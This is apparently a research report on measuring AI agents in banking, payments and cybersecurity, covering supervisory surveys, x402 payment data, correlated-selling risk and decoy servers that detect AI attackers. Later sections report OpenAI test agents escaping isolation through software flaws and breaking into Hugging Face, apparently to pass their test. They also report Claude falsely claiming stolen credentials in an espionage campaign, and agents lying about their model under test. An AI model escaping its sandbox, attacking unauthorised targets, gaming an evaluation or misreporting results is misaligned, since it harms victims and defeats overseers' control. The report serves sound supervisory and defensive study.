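The authorities told the FSB that their main obstacles were definitions that vary and change, the cost and scope of monitoring, and the difficulty of judging how critical an AI service is. The problem with definitions is worse for agents than for older models, for the reasons above.

Surveys are a burden on both firms and authorities. A financial authority usually needs follow-up conversations to interpret the answers, and AI suppliers are often outside its remit. Authorities suggested reducing surveys to a few valuable questions, adding questions to existing collections and sharing data between regulators of different sectors. Adding to existing collections looks the most practical for agents, because a bank that already fills in an annual return on operational risk could add a page on agents without setting up a new process.

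Judging how critical an agent is takes knowledge of the bank's operations that a survey rarely provides. An agent that matches invoices to orders may look unimportant but be critical on the last day of the month. Useful follow-up questions would be how long the bank could continue the work without the agent and when it last tried to do so.

Some authorities also mentioned a conflict with their policy of technological neutrality, under which the same rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. They prefer to keep that policy, which has advantages for rules but need not apply to records. A supervisor can treat a mistaken payment the same way whether a clerk or an AI agent sent it, and still ask which one did.

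### Incident reports and FIRE

A shared format matters most for incident reports. In April 2025, the FSB published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), a standard way for firms and authorities to report operational and cyber incidents. The FSB suggests also using it for incidents that involve AI. If authorities in two countries receive reports in the same format, they can more easily see that the same faulty model caused trouble in both.

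A common format helps only if the firm enters the relevant facts. Suppose the payment agent sends 40 payments to a supplier's old bank account. The bank could accurately report this as "misdirected payments caused by outdated supplier details" and never mention the agent. The authority would then miss the case when searching its reports for AI incidents. It could find such cases if firms also reported whether an agent took part, which action it carried out, whether a person had approved that action first, and which model the agent ran on. The authority should also let firms answer "not known", since an investigator may need weeks to establish these facts.

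Firms may not be ready to provide this. Stephen T, an individual respondent to the FSB's 2026 consultation, cites a Wolters Kluwer survey that asked 230 American banking professionals which AI risk their institution was least prepared for. About 38% chose regulatory reporting of an AI failure, and another 34% chose the procedures for shutting a model down. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance software and stands to gain from such worries, but the answers are a reason to expect patchy reports at first.

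Early growth in reported incidents will therefore be hard to interpret. Agents may be failing more often, banks may be using more of them, or staff may have learned to fill in the new field. The authority could at least separate the first explanation from the second by dividing the number of incidents by the number of agents in the inventories.

### What firms should record about agents

The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 consultation proposed 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, one of which concerns risk management and documentation. The Board offered them as options, not as an international standard, so a supervisor that wants particular records from every bank will have to require them under its own rules.

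A case study in the draft is more specific about agents than a general call for documentation. Stephen T describes it as involving an inventory that records each agent's tools, components and guardrails, and its "certification" to work within set boundaries. He recommended moving the main elements of this example into the practice itself and giving each agent a unique identity and an accountable owner. This would help a bank count its agents, because without stable identities it may list an agent twice after an upgrade or lose track of one when its owner leaves.

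The final version came out in October 2026. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the practices include procedures for documenting how a firm uses AI and for assessing each application's importance and risk, both at the start and while it is running. The final version also recommends writing down when an agent needs human approval. Once a bank has done this, a supervisor can check the rule against what the agent did. For example, if the rule requires approval for payments above £5,000 and the agent sent the same supplier three payments of £4,900 on one day, the rule may need to cover daily totals.

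The Board also dropped a line from its draft that told firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees". CNA reports that the final text instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This change is sensible for record-keeping. A staff file lists a person's role and manager, but a bank also needs a record of an agent's actions, because an agent with the role "pay approved invoices" may do this in a way nobody planned.

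Some of this information should already exist at the largest banks. JPMorganChase's response to the consultation lists practices it has identified for governing agents, including making each agent's actions traceable, defining its identity and the authority delegated to it, and setting limits beyond which riskier actions go to a person. This is the bank's own account, given while it was still adapting its controls. A small bank that buys its agents may have to get the same details from its supplier, and should ask for them before signing the contract.

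An inventory entry for the payment agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity and owner | AP-017; head of accounts payable |
| Stage | Trial from November 2025; routine use since March 2026 |
| Model | Name and version; supplied through the accounting software |
| Tools and logins | Reads invoices and balances; sends payments from one account |
| Approval needed | For new payees and for payments above £500 |
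| Actions in the last quarter | 4,100 payments, 1,300 of them individually approved first |
| Last change | In June 2026, the bank raised the limit from £200 to £500 |

The dates and the number of actions are the most valuable entries for a supervisor because they show that a trial became routine, that the limit more than doubled, and that the agent sent 2,800 payments in a quarter without individual approval. The bank can easily leave them out because it does not need them to describe the agent.

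### Five survey questions

Until most banks keep such inventories, supervisors will still depend on questionnaires. The questions below are short enough to add to an existing return. They cover September so that every firm describes the same period.

| Question | Wrong answer it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. On 30 September, how many systems did your firm have in which a language model could use tools, for example to search a database or send a payment? Leave out chatbots without tools and models that only produce a score. | A firm reports a simple chatbot or an ordinary fraud model as an agent |
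| 2. Put each system in one group: (a) tests without real customers, money or live systems; (b) trials on real work with an end date or a restricted group of users; (c) routine work. Give the start date of each trial. | A firm reports a pilot as adoption, or calls a system that has run for two years a pilot |
| 3. Of the systems in groups (b) and (c), how many can only read information or draft something for a person to carry out? How many can carry out an action in another system, with or without approval? | An agent that drafts a payment counts the same as one that sends it |
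| 4. In September, how many payments, account changes and security changes did these systems carry out? In how many cases had a person seen and accepted that particular action first? | A firm reports an unused permission as activity, or a check after the event as approval |
| 5. Which answers come from logs or an inventory, and which are estimates? If nobody has checked the software you buy from suppliers, write "not checked". | A firm answers "none" because nobody has looked |

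A bank with 14 such systems might put four in group (a), five in (b) and five in (c). Of the ten in (b) and (c), eight only read or draft; the other two are the payment agent and a security agent that can isolate laptops. A survey with a single question about adoption would record only that this bank is an adopter. Its answers to the five questions would show that just two of its systems can act on anything outside themselves, and how often they do.

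The answers can also move in different directions. A year later, the bank might have 25 systems but require approval for nearly every payment. The answers to question 1 would then show rapid growth, while those to question 4 would show that far fewer payments go out before anyone has seen them. A supervisor should publish both sets of answers.

Question 3 is likely to cause the most trouble, because a bank could plausibly say that an agent only drafts payments even if the agent releases them after a fixed delay. The form should state that an agent counts as carrying out any action that happens without a further human step, and that agents working together on one task count as one system.

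Before sending the form to everyone, the supervisor could ask two departments in each of a few banks to complete it separately. If the technology department reports six agents that can act and the risk department reports two, either the question is unclear or the risk department does not know about four of them. An inspector can find out which by going through the six agents with both departments. This takes a few days and may turn up unapproved agents before the survey begins.

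The supervisor will eventually have to change the wording of its question as agents change. When it does, it should ask a group of banks both versions in the same round. If those banks report 200 agents under the old wording and 260 under the new, the supervisor knows that the new wording added 60 agents and can avoid reporting them as growth.

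## Observing what agents do in payments and markets

A bank can describe its own agents in a questionnaire, but it knows less about the agents its customers use to shop, pay and trade. Payment companies, brokers and blockchains record those actions as they happen, but an ordinary payment record contains little more than a payer, a payee, an amount and a time. It looks the same whether a clerk, a script or an AI agent sent the money, so someone has to label the action as an agent's, or an analyst has to infer that from patterns in the records.

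| Route | What it records | Who holds the record | Which agents it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card networks' agent schemes | A purchase with a credential made for agents | The network, the merchant and the bank that issued the card | Those that use an ordinary card number |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Proof that a user authorised the purchase | The companies that handle the purchase | Those whose developer or merchant does not use AP2 |
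| x402 and other blockchain payments | Addresses, amount and time | Anyone who looks | Those that pay by card or bank transfer; the rest look like scripts |
| Brokers' interfaces for software | The order, the account and the software's key | The broker | Those that trade through the broker's website |
| Signed web traffic | A signature that identifies the agent or its operator | The website | Those that do not sign |
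| Checks before an action runs | The proposed action, the decision and the outcome | The financial firm | Customers' agents, and any that avoid the check |

Nobody can yet say what percentage of agents each route misses, because that would require a count of the unlabelled ones.

### Card payments

Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a token that replaces the card number. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*, the scheme verifies that the buyer authorised the agent, and both the merchant and the card's issuer know that an agent is involved. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent records what the buyer wanted. If a customer asks for running shoes under £80 and the agent buys a £300 pair, this record could help settle the dispute. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain data company TRM Labs, explains that AP2 is also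 meant to prove that the user authorised the agent's purchases.

The networks could count labelled purchases exactly, but they have published very little. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year and did not disclose how many came from agents. Visa's chief executive called the business "very small", though even 0.1% of the total would be 281 million transactions.

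The best public estimate, from research that Mastercard cited in July 2026, is that agents were involved in 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions, accounting for 0.2% of total value. The average purchase involving an agent was therefore about half the size of the average online purchase. The estimate covers "agent-mediated" transactions, which may include cases where an agent found the product and a person paid for it, so the share of transactions in which an agent made the payment could be lower.

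Card companies are still working out how to recognise agents reliably. Business News This Week's *Visa Advances Global Agentic Commerce* describes a Visa programme that tests how merchants and payment companies can recognise and process agents' transactions. The programme expanded to more than 140 participants in November 2026. Some processors give agents one-time card numbers instead of tokens, a practice Mastercard does not support. Merchants may be unable to tell these purchases from other card payments.

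Visa expects automatic invoice payments to be among the first uses of agents to catch on commercially. A supervisor should not rely on card data to track these payments, because many firms pay suppliers by bank transfer, where none of these labels apply.

### Stablecoin payments and fake activity

x402 is a protocol for small payments between programs. Nearly all of them use USDC, a stablecoin, which is a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. Suppose an agent wants a credit report from a data seller. It requests the report, the seller's server replies with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the authorisation and submits the payment to a public blockchain.

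An x402 payment does not require an AI agent. A script that buys the same stock quote every minute leaves a record identical to an agent's, so total x402 volume is weak evidence of agent activity. Hodge found about $52.7 million in x402 payments across 198.9 million transactions between May 2025 and September 2026, an average of 26 cents each. To isolate likely commerce, Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million, about half the total.

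Hodge then applied two tests for agents. To pass the permissive test, a payer's payments had to average less than a dollar and vary in amount. The strict test also required that this pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public registry of agents or pay more than one seller. Payers who passed the permissive test accounted for 7.5% of the remaining money, or roughly $1.9 million over 16 months. Those who passed the strict test accounted for 0.6%, or roughly $150,000.

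The true figure could still lie outside this range. Hodge acknowledges that an agent that always pays one service the same price would look like a script. Both tests would also exclude an agent that pays £400 invoices, while a script that buys at varying prices could pass them. The filter on sellers is also a drawback for early monitoring, because it removes a new service with six real customers along with the fake services.

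Much of the activity these filters remove is artificial. Some people pay themselves to make a service look popular (wash trading), and developers send payments to test their software. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon real or gamed* reports that a filter built by the data company Artemis marked an average of 64% of x402 transactions as "gamed" between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90% on the worst day. Artemis keeps the filter's details private so that projects cannot evade it, but this also prevents supervisors from checking it.

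The estimated share of fake x402 activity depends on whether analysts count buyers, transactions or money. CryptoRank's *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth*, a summary of other analysts' findings, says that Artemis flagged about 48% of transactions but 81% of the money. In x402watch's *Wash Report* (2026), an anonymous dashboard, 17% of buyers active in the 30 days to 2 May looked like self-tests or suspected wash traders, yet only 49% of the volume was real, so a few fake buyers can evidently produce a lot of traffic. CryptoRank also gives three trackers' estimates of 30-day volume: $24 million, about $3 million and under $2 million. Both sources are weak, but all the evidence suggests that unfiltered x402 totals include a lot of fake activity, and a report on agents should not use them.

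Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, based on Visa-funded research with Artemis, reports $15.0 million in x402 payments across 109.6 million transactions up to 21 April 2026, after removing known wash trading and tests. That is about 14 cents per payment, although Visa says the average is a fraction of a cent. Visa may mean the typical payment, with a few larger ones raising the mean. The newer Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and Tempo, settled only about $25,000 in its first few weeks. Neither total separates payments made by AI agents from those made by scripts.

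Agents can also send cryptocurrency without x402, for example through Coinbase's tool. The blockchain records the transfer but not which tool sent it. Public registries let people declare that an address belongs to an agent, but Hodge says that most participants don't use them and that nobody verifies the claims.

### Brokers and websites

An agent can trade through a broker's API, its interface for software. For example, the most downloaded high-stakes action tool in Stein's single-country group connects agents to the trading platform MetaTrader. The broker can usually tell that software sent an order, because the software has to present a key. But firms have used trading software for decades, and the key doesn't show whether a language model chose the trade. Stein's download counts don't measure how many orders agents place.

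A key also works with only one broker. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that such keys identify a user or device and cannot be used to track an AI system from one service to another. If an agent sells the same stock through two brokers, neither broker can see the total sold. Brokers could issue separate keys for agents and require customers to use them, so that each firm could at least count the orders agents place through it.

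Websites can identify agents before any order arrives. The company that runs the agent signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a matching public key. This is safer than relying on a name in the request, which any program can copy. However, counting signed visits would be a poor way to measure purchases, since an agent may compare prices at twenty shops and buy from one. To count purchases, the shop would have to link signatures to orders.

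### Checks before an action runs

Most financial records show only actions that went ahead, so a bank can learn more if its agents must submit every action for a check first. In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a white paper describing such a system, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). MAS developed SAFR with financial institutions and fintechs. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR covers agents that initiate payments, submit trading orders or approve credit.

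The Business Times' *The rise of the 'digital colleague'?* describes a system that checks whether an agent is registered, finds the controls that apply to its proposed action, and decides how to handle it. An audit log records the proposed action, the basis for the decision and the outcome, whatever the decision was. If a payment agent tries to send £4,900 to a new payee, the log might show that the bank's rule required human approval and that a manager refused.

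These logs would be a supervisor's best source on what agents try to do. A rise in refused payments could reveal a faulty model or an attack before any money leaves the bank. The logs would also give the total number of actions the agents proposed, which is the denominator for calculating rates.

For now, the supervisor cannot expect to find such logs at every bank. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. A compliance software executive quoted by The Business Times says many banks are still running AI pilots in controlled environments. The check also works only if the agent cannot bypass it, for example by paying through a browser.

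### Identifiers for agents

A common identifier could connect the records that brokers, banks and websites hold separately. Chan and colleagues propose giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. The ID contains a unique string and information such as the system's documentation, its past incidents, and links to any instances that created this one or that this one created. If a payment agent starts a new instance for every invoice, those links would let an investigator add up the payments.

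*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work across the internet. A bank's inventory number is a local identifier that a broker would not recognise, so the supervisor would need a way to match the bank's records with the broker's. With identifiers that several firms recognise, governments could also compile statistics on how much agents operate in high-risk settings, a use that *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests.

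Banks could require AI systems to have an ID for large transactions, or limit how often systems without one can use a service. Chan and colleagues recommend trying this in a few settings where AI systems can have a large effect, including finance. They would still let systems without IDs use the services, because IDs carry privacy risks and requiring them could shut out people who run their own agents.

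The main objection is that an agent using a customer's ordinary browser and account carries no ID. The bank sees the customer's login and a payment, and has no obvious reason to ask for anything else. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) acknowledges that requiring IDs is harder where a service also deals with people and ordinary software. Chan and colleagues suggest using tests that distinguish people from programs and requiring an ID from anyone who fails, but they concede that software is getting better at passing such tests. Users could also lend IDs to each other, and thieves could steal them.

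These gaps make IDs less useful for monitoring, but not useless. A bank that runs an agent itself can attach an ID to all of the agent's payments. Customers' agents are harder to track, and the customers with the most to hide are the least likely to identify theirs. The count of labelled payments is therefore a lower bound on agent payments, and it can grow even when agent activity does not. For example, labelled payments could rise from 100 one year to 400 the next while agents make 1,000 payments in both years.

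### Four measures for financial stability

Once some transactions carry labels, a supervisor can ask whether agents could disrupt a market or a payment system. The simplest measure is agents' *share of transactions*, which needs separate figures for number and value. An agent that makes thousands of 26-cent payments may raise agents' share of the number of transactions without noticeably changing their share of the value. Hodge notes that controls designed around human payments handle this badly, because agents' payments are too small to reach almost any limit on value but frequent enough to exceed almost every limit on number.

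An average share can hide *concentration*. Suppose agents make 5% of a bond's trades over a day, but make all of them in one hour that has 10% of the day's trading. They make half of the trades in that hour. Supervisors should calculate the share by market and by hour. They can also check how much activity depends on a few participants or assets. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports that about 4,000 blockchain wallets account for about 90% of adjusted x402 spending, and Hodge found that 99.6% of the money moved in USDC. If that stablecoin failed, nearly all x402 payments would stop.

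*Correlation* shows whether agents act together. An analyst can compare hourly net purchases (purchases minus sales) for each pair of agents. A correlation of 1 means two agents always move together, and 0 means their trades are unrelated. To separate the effects of a shared model and shared news, the analyst should compare pairs that share a model with pairs that do not, and with human traders over the same hours.

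*Early signs of stress* depend on the market. For a bond, the supervisor could watch whether the gap between buying and selling prices widens as agents sell or stop trading. For a bank, it could watch how quickly money leaves accounts that agents can use. A sudden rise in refused actions in SAFR-style logs would be another sign.

Public data currently support only rough estimates of agents' share and of concentration in x402. The other two measures require exchange, broker and bank records that identify the agent and, to measure correlation, its model.

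### Why a small share can matter

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses game theory to explain how AI could make a crisis worse. In the model, financial institutions under stress choose whether to run, for example by selling assets, or to stay. Running becomes more attractive if others are likely to run, because the first to sell gets a better price. AI systems that learn from the same data may interpret a warning sign the same way, and each has a reason to act before the others. They can also act so fast that the authorities have little time to step in.

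AI agents can worsen a financial crisis without communicating or intending harm. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI makes crises faster and more severe by amplifying existing weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing and shortages of cash. Agents that behave alike could also calm a market if they all judged it better to stay in, so correlated behaviour is a warning sign only when combined with information about what the agents would do under stress.

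A small example shows why correlation matters. Suppose investors trade £100 million of a bond every hour, and 50 agents each buy or sell £100,000 of it, so the agents account for 5% of trading. Suppose also that dealers can absorb £3 million of net sales by the agents in an hour before cutting the price sharply.

If each agent is equally likely to buy or sell and decides independently, most trades cancel out. The typical imbalance (the standard deviation) is £100,000 × √50, or about £0.7 million. At least 40 of the 50 agents would have to sell for net sales to reach the £3 million limit, which would happen by chance about once in 84,000 hours. If all 50 sell together, net sales are £5 million and the price falls sharply.

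There are many possibilities between these extremes. For *n* agents that each trade an amount *a*, with a correlation of ρ between every pair, the typical imbalance is *a*√(*n*[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]). In this example, it gives the following results:

| Correlation between each pair | Typical imbalance |
|---|---|
| 0 | £0.7 million |
| 0.1 | £1.7 million |
| 0.5 | £3.6 million |
| 1 | £5.0 million |

A correlation of 0.1 more than doubles the imbalance, although the agents' share is still 5%. Rapid selling makes the problem worse. If all 50 agents sell within one minute, their £5 million is about three times the £1.7 million that normally trades in that time. The fall in price could force funds that have borrowed money to sell as well. In a larger market, dealers might absorb the same £5 million, so a supervisor needs to compare agents' likely net sales with how much the market can absorb.

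There is little direct evidence that agents behave like this. Danielsson and Uthemann offer a theory, not data on real agents. The study of ChatGPT outages suggests that dependence on one model can affect trading, but it does not show that agents sell together. Agents' payment volumes are also too small today to show what would happen if agents handled a substantial part of a market.

Shared tools, as well as shared models, could cause correlation among agents. Hsu and colleagues warn that a compromised tool in a bank's shared platform could affect every agent built on it at once, while each agent's own record looked normal. This is another reason to link each agent's record to the record of its platform.

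To get better evidence before a crisis, the supervisor could ask several firms to run copies of their trading agents in a simulated market, give the agents the same bad news, and record how many sell and how quickly. Repeating the test with different models would show how much of the correlation comes from firms using the same model. Danielsson and Uthemann also propose a registry of AI systems, which could help the supervisor choose which firms to test. Agents may behave differently when the money is real, but if 45 out of 50 sold within a minute in the simulation, the supervisor would have good reason to examine the agents' limits before their share of trading grows.

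## Measuring agents in cybersecurity work and in attacks

Agent activity is harder to measure in cybersecurity than in finance, where a payment leaves a record even when nobody knows that an agent sent it. A company's defensive agents leave traces mainly in its internal logs, and attackers try not to leave any. Most public evidence on both therefore consists of cases that someone chose to describe. These cases help show what agents can do, but not how often they do it.

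### What agents do for defenders

Security teams sort alerts, look for and fix flaws in software, and test their defences by attacking their own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used language models during the break-in of July 2026. A model that sorts alerts from the company's security logs helped reveal the intruder. Staff then ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the intruder's actions, which took hours rather than the usual days.

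In both uses, the models read records and drew conclusions. According to the disclosure, the company's teams handled the response, which included closing the flaws, rebuilding machines and replacing stolen credentials. The disclosure doesn't mention an agent doing any of this. Hugging Face has also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a human responder within minutes. The model that sorts alerts may not count as an agent under the tool-based definition, because it can label an alert without using tools.

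The same case shows why model providers' usage data can miss defensive work. Hugging Face staff first sent the attack logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own computers, so the commercial providers would have seen only refused requests that looked like an attack.

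A survey could show how common such uses are if it selects security teams at random and asks about each task separately. For example, it could ask how many alerts an agent closed last month without anyone looking at them, and how many machines it disconnected. Teams should also recheck a random sample of the closed alerts, because when an agent dismisses a real attack, no one knows to report it.

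Agents have gone further in contests. In the AI Cyber Challenge of August 2025, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams could not adjust their systems after submitting them. Yun In-su, who led the winning team, says in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Cybersecurity in 'turbulent transition period' as AI changes game, KAIST professor says* (2025) that AI can now detect flaws and revise its own defences without help. The contest is evidence that agents can do this work, but not that companies let them repair live systems. Live repairs are riskier than contest ones because a bad repair to a bank's payment server could stop payments.

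### Credited vulnerabilities, bug bounties and restricted access

Companies that fix a flaw in their software often list it in the CVE catalogue, a public register of known flaws, and credit whoever reported it. The number of entries credited to AI systems or the companies that make them is an imperfect measure of defensive work, because it can include flaws that agents found while breaking in somewhere. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that the release notes for Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says that its agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to get out of their test environment, and that it reported these flaws to the program's developer. At least some of the eight CVEs were therefore probably discovered during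 break-ins.

A credit to a company also does not show whether an agent or an employee found the flaw, and one investigation of one product can produce many entries. For each entry, an analyst should record who or what found the flaw, whether the system's owner had permitted the search, whether a person confirmed the result, and whether users can install a fix.

Bug-bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, provide another count. Agents make reports easier to write, so the number of reports can grow much faster than the number of real flaws found. Suppose a programme receives 1,000 reports a month, of which 200 are valid, and a year later receives 3,000, of which 250 are valid. Reports have tripled, but valid ones have risen by only a quarter. The reports also don't show whether an agent helped, so the company would have to ask the reporter.

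AI companies reserve some of their strongest security capabilities for approved users. Anthropic does this with its Mythos model, and OpenAI with its Daybreak programme. A supervisor could use the enrolment lists to find organisations to question, but enrolment is a poor measure of use. One member might be a bank with hundreds of engineers, and another a small research team. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) used membership of a cybersecurity programme to have Claude Opus 5 attack decoy systems in a laboratory, which is legitimate research but doesn't protect any company's network. Defenders who run open-weight models, as Hugging Face did, don't need to enrol.

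The supervisor could ask each programme how many members used the model in the past month, which sectors they belong to, and whether they used it on their own systems or a client's. The supervisor would still have to ask the members whether the model only reported flaws or also made changes.

### Why the same record can fit defence and attack

Defenders and attackers use many of the same agents. Artex, for example, is an open-source agent for penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission. Its GitHub page limits it to personal learning, code research and local checks. But The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* reports that the security company CrowdStrike found an attacker had used Artex against South Korean financial firms. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes an attacker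 who set up Strix, another penetration-testing agent, on someone else's AI server. A download of either tool doesn't show whether the user has permission to attack the target.

Model providers have the same problem with requests, as the blocked analysis at Hugging Face and the "red team" clusters in Anthropic's API traffic show. The victim may not know either. Hugging Face could tell that its intruder was an autonomous agent, apparently built on a framework for security research, but couldn't tell which model it used. The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's agents taking a cybersecurity test.

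OpenAI had authorised its agents to attack targets inside the test, but neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had authorised them to attack Hugging Face. One session can therefore contain both a permitted test and an intrusion. An observer should record permission separately for each target and count unintended intrusions separately from deliberate attacks. Labelling the whole session "authorised testing" would leave the intrusion out of the count, while labelling it "attack" would wrongly suggest that a criminal was responsible.

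### What threat reports and investigations can establish

Model providers can see an attacker's instructions and the agent's tool calls. In November 2025, Anthropic reported on an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. Few outsiders could make such an estimate, because the victims see only what reaches their own systems.

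A provider is less able to judge results. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. A count of successful attacks based on the agent's messages would therefore be too high, so the provider needs confirmation from the victims.

Security companies instead start with the victim's systems and any computers they can link to the attacker. In its report of 7 October 2026 on the South Korean attacks, CrowdStrike drew on the attacker's sessions with AI coding tools and on two servers. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the compromised systems included one bank's loan inquiry service and another bank's mobile system for employees. CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. Nobody has yet confirmed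 who the attacker was, how far the intrusions reached or how much data the attacker took.

The evidence that the attacker used AI is stronger than the evidence of who the attacker was. The sessions show which models the attacker used and some of what the attacker asked for, including help finding places that sell stolen Korean data. The personal details come from a CV the attacker asked Claude to write. A man who answered a call to the phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter.

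Investigators were fortunate to have these sessions, because a bank's ordinary logs record the commands that reached its systems but not the conversation that produced them. Pasquini and colleagues mention a similar campaign in which the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the model and the agent program from logs and settings the attacker had accidentally exposed. Published cases probably overrepresent careless attackers, because those who protect their records are less likely to appear in such reports.

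The South Korean case also shows how hard it is to decide what counts as one attack. The Business Times reports that since late September, at least nine banks have either disclosed that they were targets or been named as targets in local media. Shinhan Bank said that the personal information of about 25,000 customers was compromised, while Kookmin Bank reported a leak that affected 119. An observer could count one attacker, one campaign, two banks that described breaches, or nine banks. The findings that the two newspapers report do not link all nine banks to this attacker, so it would be wrong to record nine agent attacks.

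According to The Korea Times, the attacker mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 as supplements through Claude Code sessions. Claude Code can apparently run with other companies' models, so a report that an attacker used Claude Code does not prove that Claude chose the actions. Investigators should record the model separately from the *harness*, the program that gives the model its tools and carries out its tool calls.

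### Decoys that look for AI attackers

A honeypot is a decoy computer set up to attract attackers. It has no legitimate users, so almost any activity on it is suspicious. The operator does not have to separate attacks from ordinary work, but still has to find out whether a visitor is an agent, a simple script or a person.

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, set up decoys at ten internet addresses in various countries, imitating servers that accept remote logins. The decoys apply two tests:

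1. The text that a visitor receives after connecting contains a hidden instruction addressed to a language model, for example to enter a meaningless command. A script has no understanding of the text and ignores it, but an agent may obey.
2. The decoy measures how quickly the visitor responds. The agents that Reworr and Volkov tested usually took about 1.7 seconds, whereas a person needs longer to read the text and type an answer.

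Neither test is enough alone, because people can also follow the instruction and most scripts respond as quickly as agents do. A visitor that follows the instruction and responds quickly is probably an agent. In one detection, the visitor followed the instruction but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov think it was probably a person.

The table shows the results of this and other decoy projects. The last two imitate Ollama, a program for running language models, so they record attacks on AI servers whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent.

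| Decoy project | Period | Activity recorded | Judged to be agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworr and Volkov | About three months, reported in January 2025 | 8,130,731 attempts | 8 possible |
| Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the same project's running count | Up to December 2025 | 16,629,593 interactions | 14 possible, 3 of which also passed the speed test |
| GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 attack sessions | Does not measure this |
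| *OllamaDrama* (2026) | 29 June to 20 September 2026 | 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses | Does not measure this |

Eight detections in 8.1 million attempts is about one in a million, but this does not mean that agents carried out one attack in a million. A script can make thousands of attempts to guess a password, while an agent might get in with a few commands. In Palisade Research's count, one address made 156,368 attempts. The 14 possible agents are also attempts, and they came from seven addresses, three of which made ten of them. Comparing the number of separate attackers would be better, although one attacker can use several addresses.

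The change over time is even harder to interpret. The project found eight possible agents in roughly its first three months but only six more in the next eleven or so, a drop from nearly three a month to about one every two months. Agent attacks may have become rarer, but it seems at least as likely that newer agents had stopped obeying hidden instructions.

Pasquini and colleagues found some support for this explanation in the laboratory. They had five models attack decoys containing an instruction to report the model's name. In 30 runs, no agent gave its real name, but the agents sent 27 replies to the address in the instruction, so a decoy could still have detected them. In all 21 runs where the researchers could check the agents' reactions fairly, the agent recognised the instruction as an attempt to manipulate it, and in 12 of those it also called the system a trap. An attacker who learns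 this can avoid the decoy or tell future agents to ignore such text.

Pasquini and colleagues therefore built decoys whose tasks help identify the visiting agent. For example, the agent has to name its model and write several maintenance notes to obtain a set of passwords. Software accepts the name if it is plausible, and otherwise compares the style of the notes with samples from known models. Two such decoys correctly identified which of 15 models the agent used in 90–92% of runs. A separate decoy correctly identified which of four harnesses the agent used in 92% of runs, for example by recording when the harness gave up on a slow request.

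The method still works when agents lie, but less well. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the agents did so in 92% of runs. Their writing style still pointed to the right model in 77%.

A supervisor cannot use these results to estimate how many attackers are agents. Every visitor in the tests was an agent, so the tests don't show how often the decoys would wrongly flag a person or a script. Reworr and Volkov recorded 8.1 million attempts. A detector that wrongly flagged one attempt in a million would produce about eight false detections among them, which is as many detections as they reported. Pasquini and colleagues have also put some decoys on the open internet and recorded real attacks by agents, including an agent whose model and harness were both outside their test set. They describe such findings as sparse and don't give a total.

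Decoys also miss targeted attacks. An agent told to break into a particular bank has no reason to visit an unknown server. A bank could place decoys inside its own network, where they would catch an agent that had already broken in. The bank should keep some of them unchanged for years so that it can compare results over time. It should also regularly test all of them with current agents to learn when the detector has stopped working.

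### How long OpenAI took to notice its own agents

The Hugging Face incident is unusually useful for studying detection because both OpenAI and Hugging Face published accounts of it. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Agents that should have been isolated got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for material that would help them pass the test. The table, based mostly on OpenAI's report, shows who noticed what.

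| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | Evidence | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI | An agent exchanging messages, and forbidden internet access | Agents were still exchanging messages in late June |
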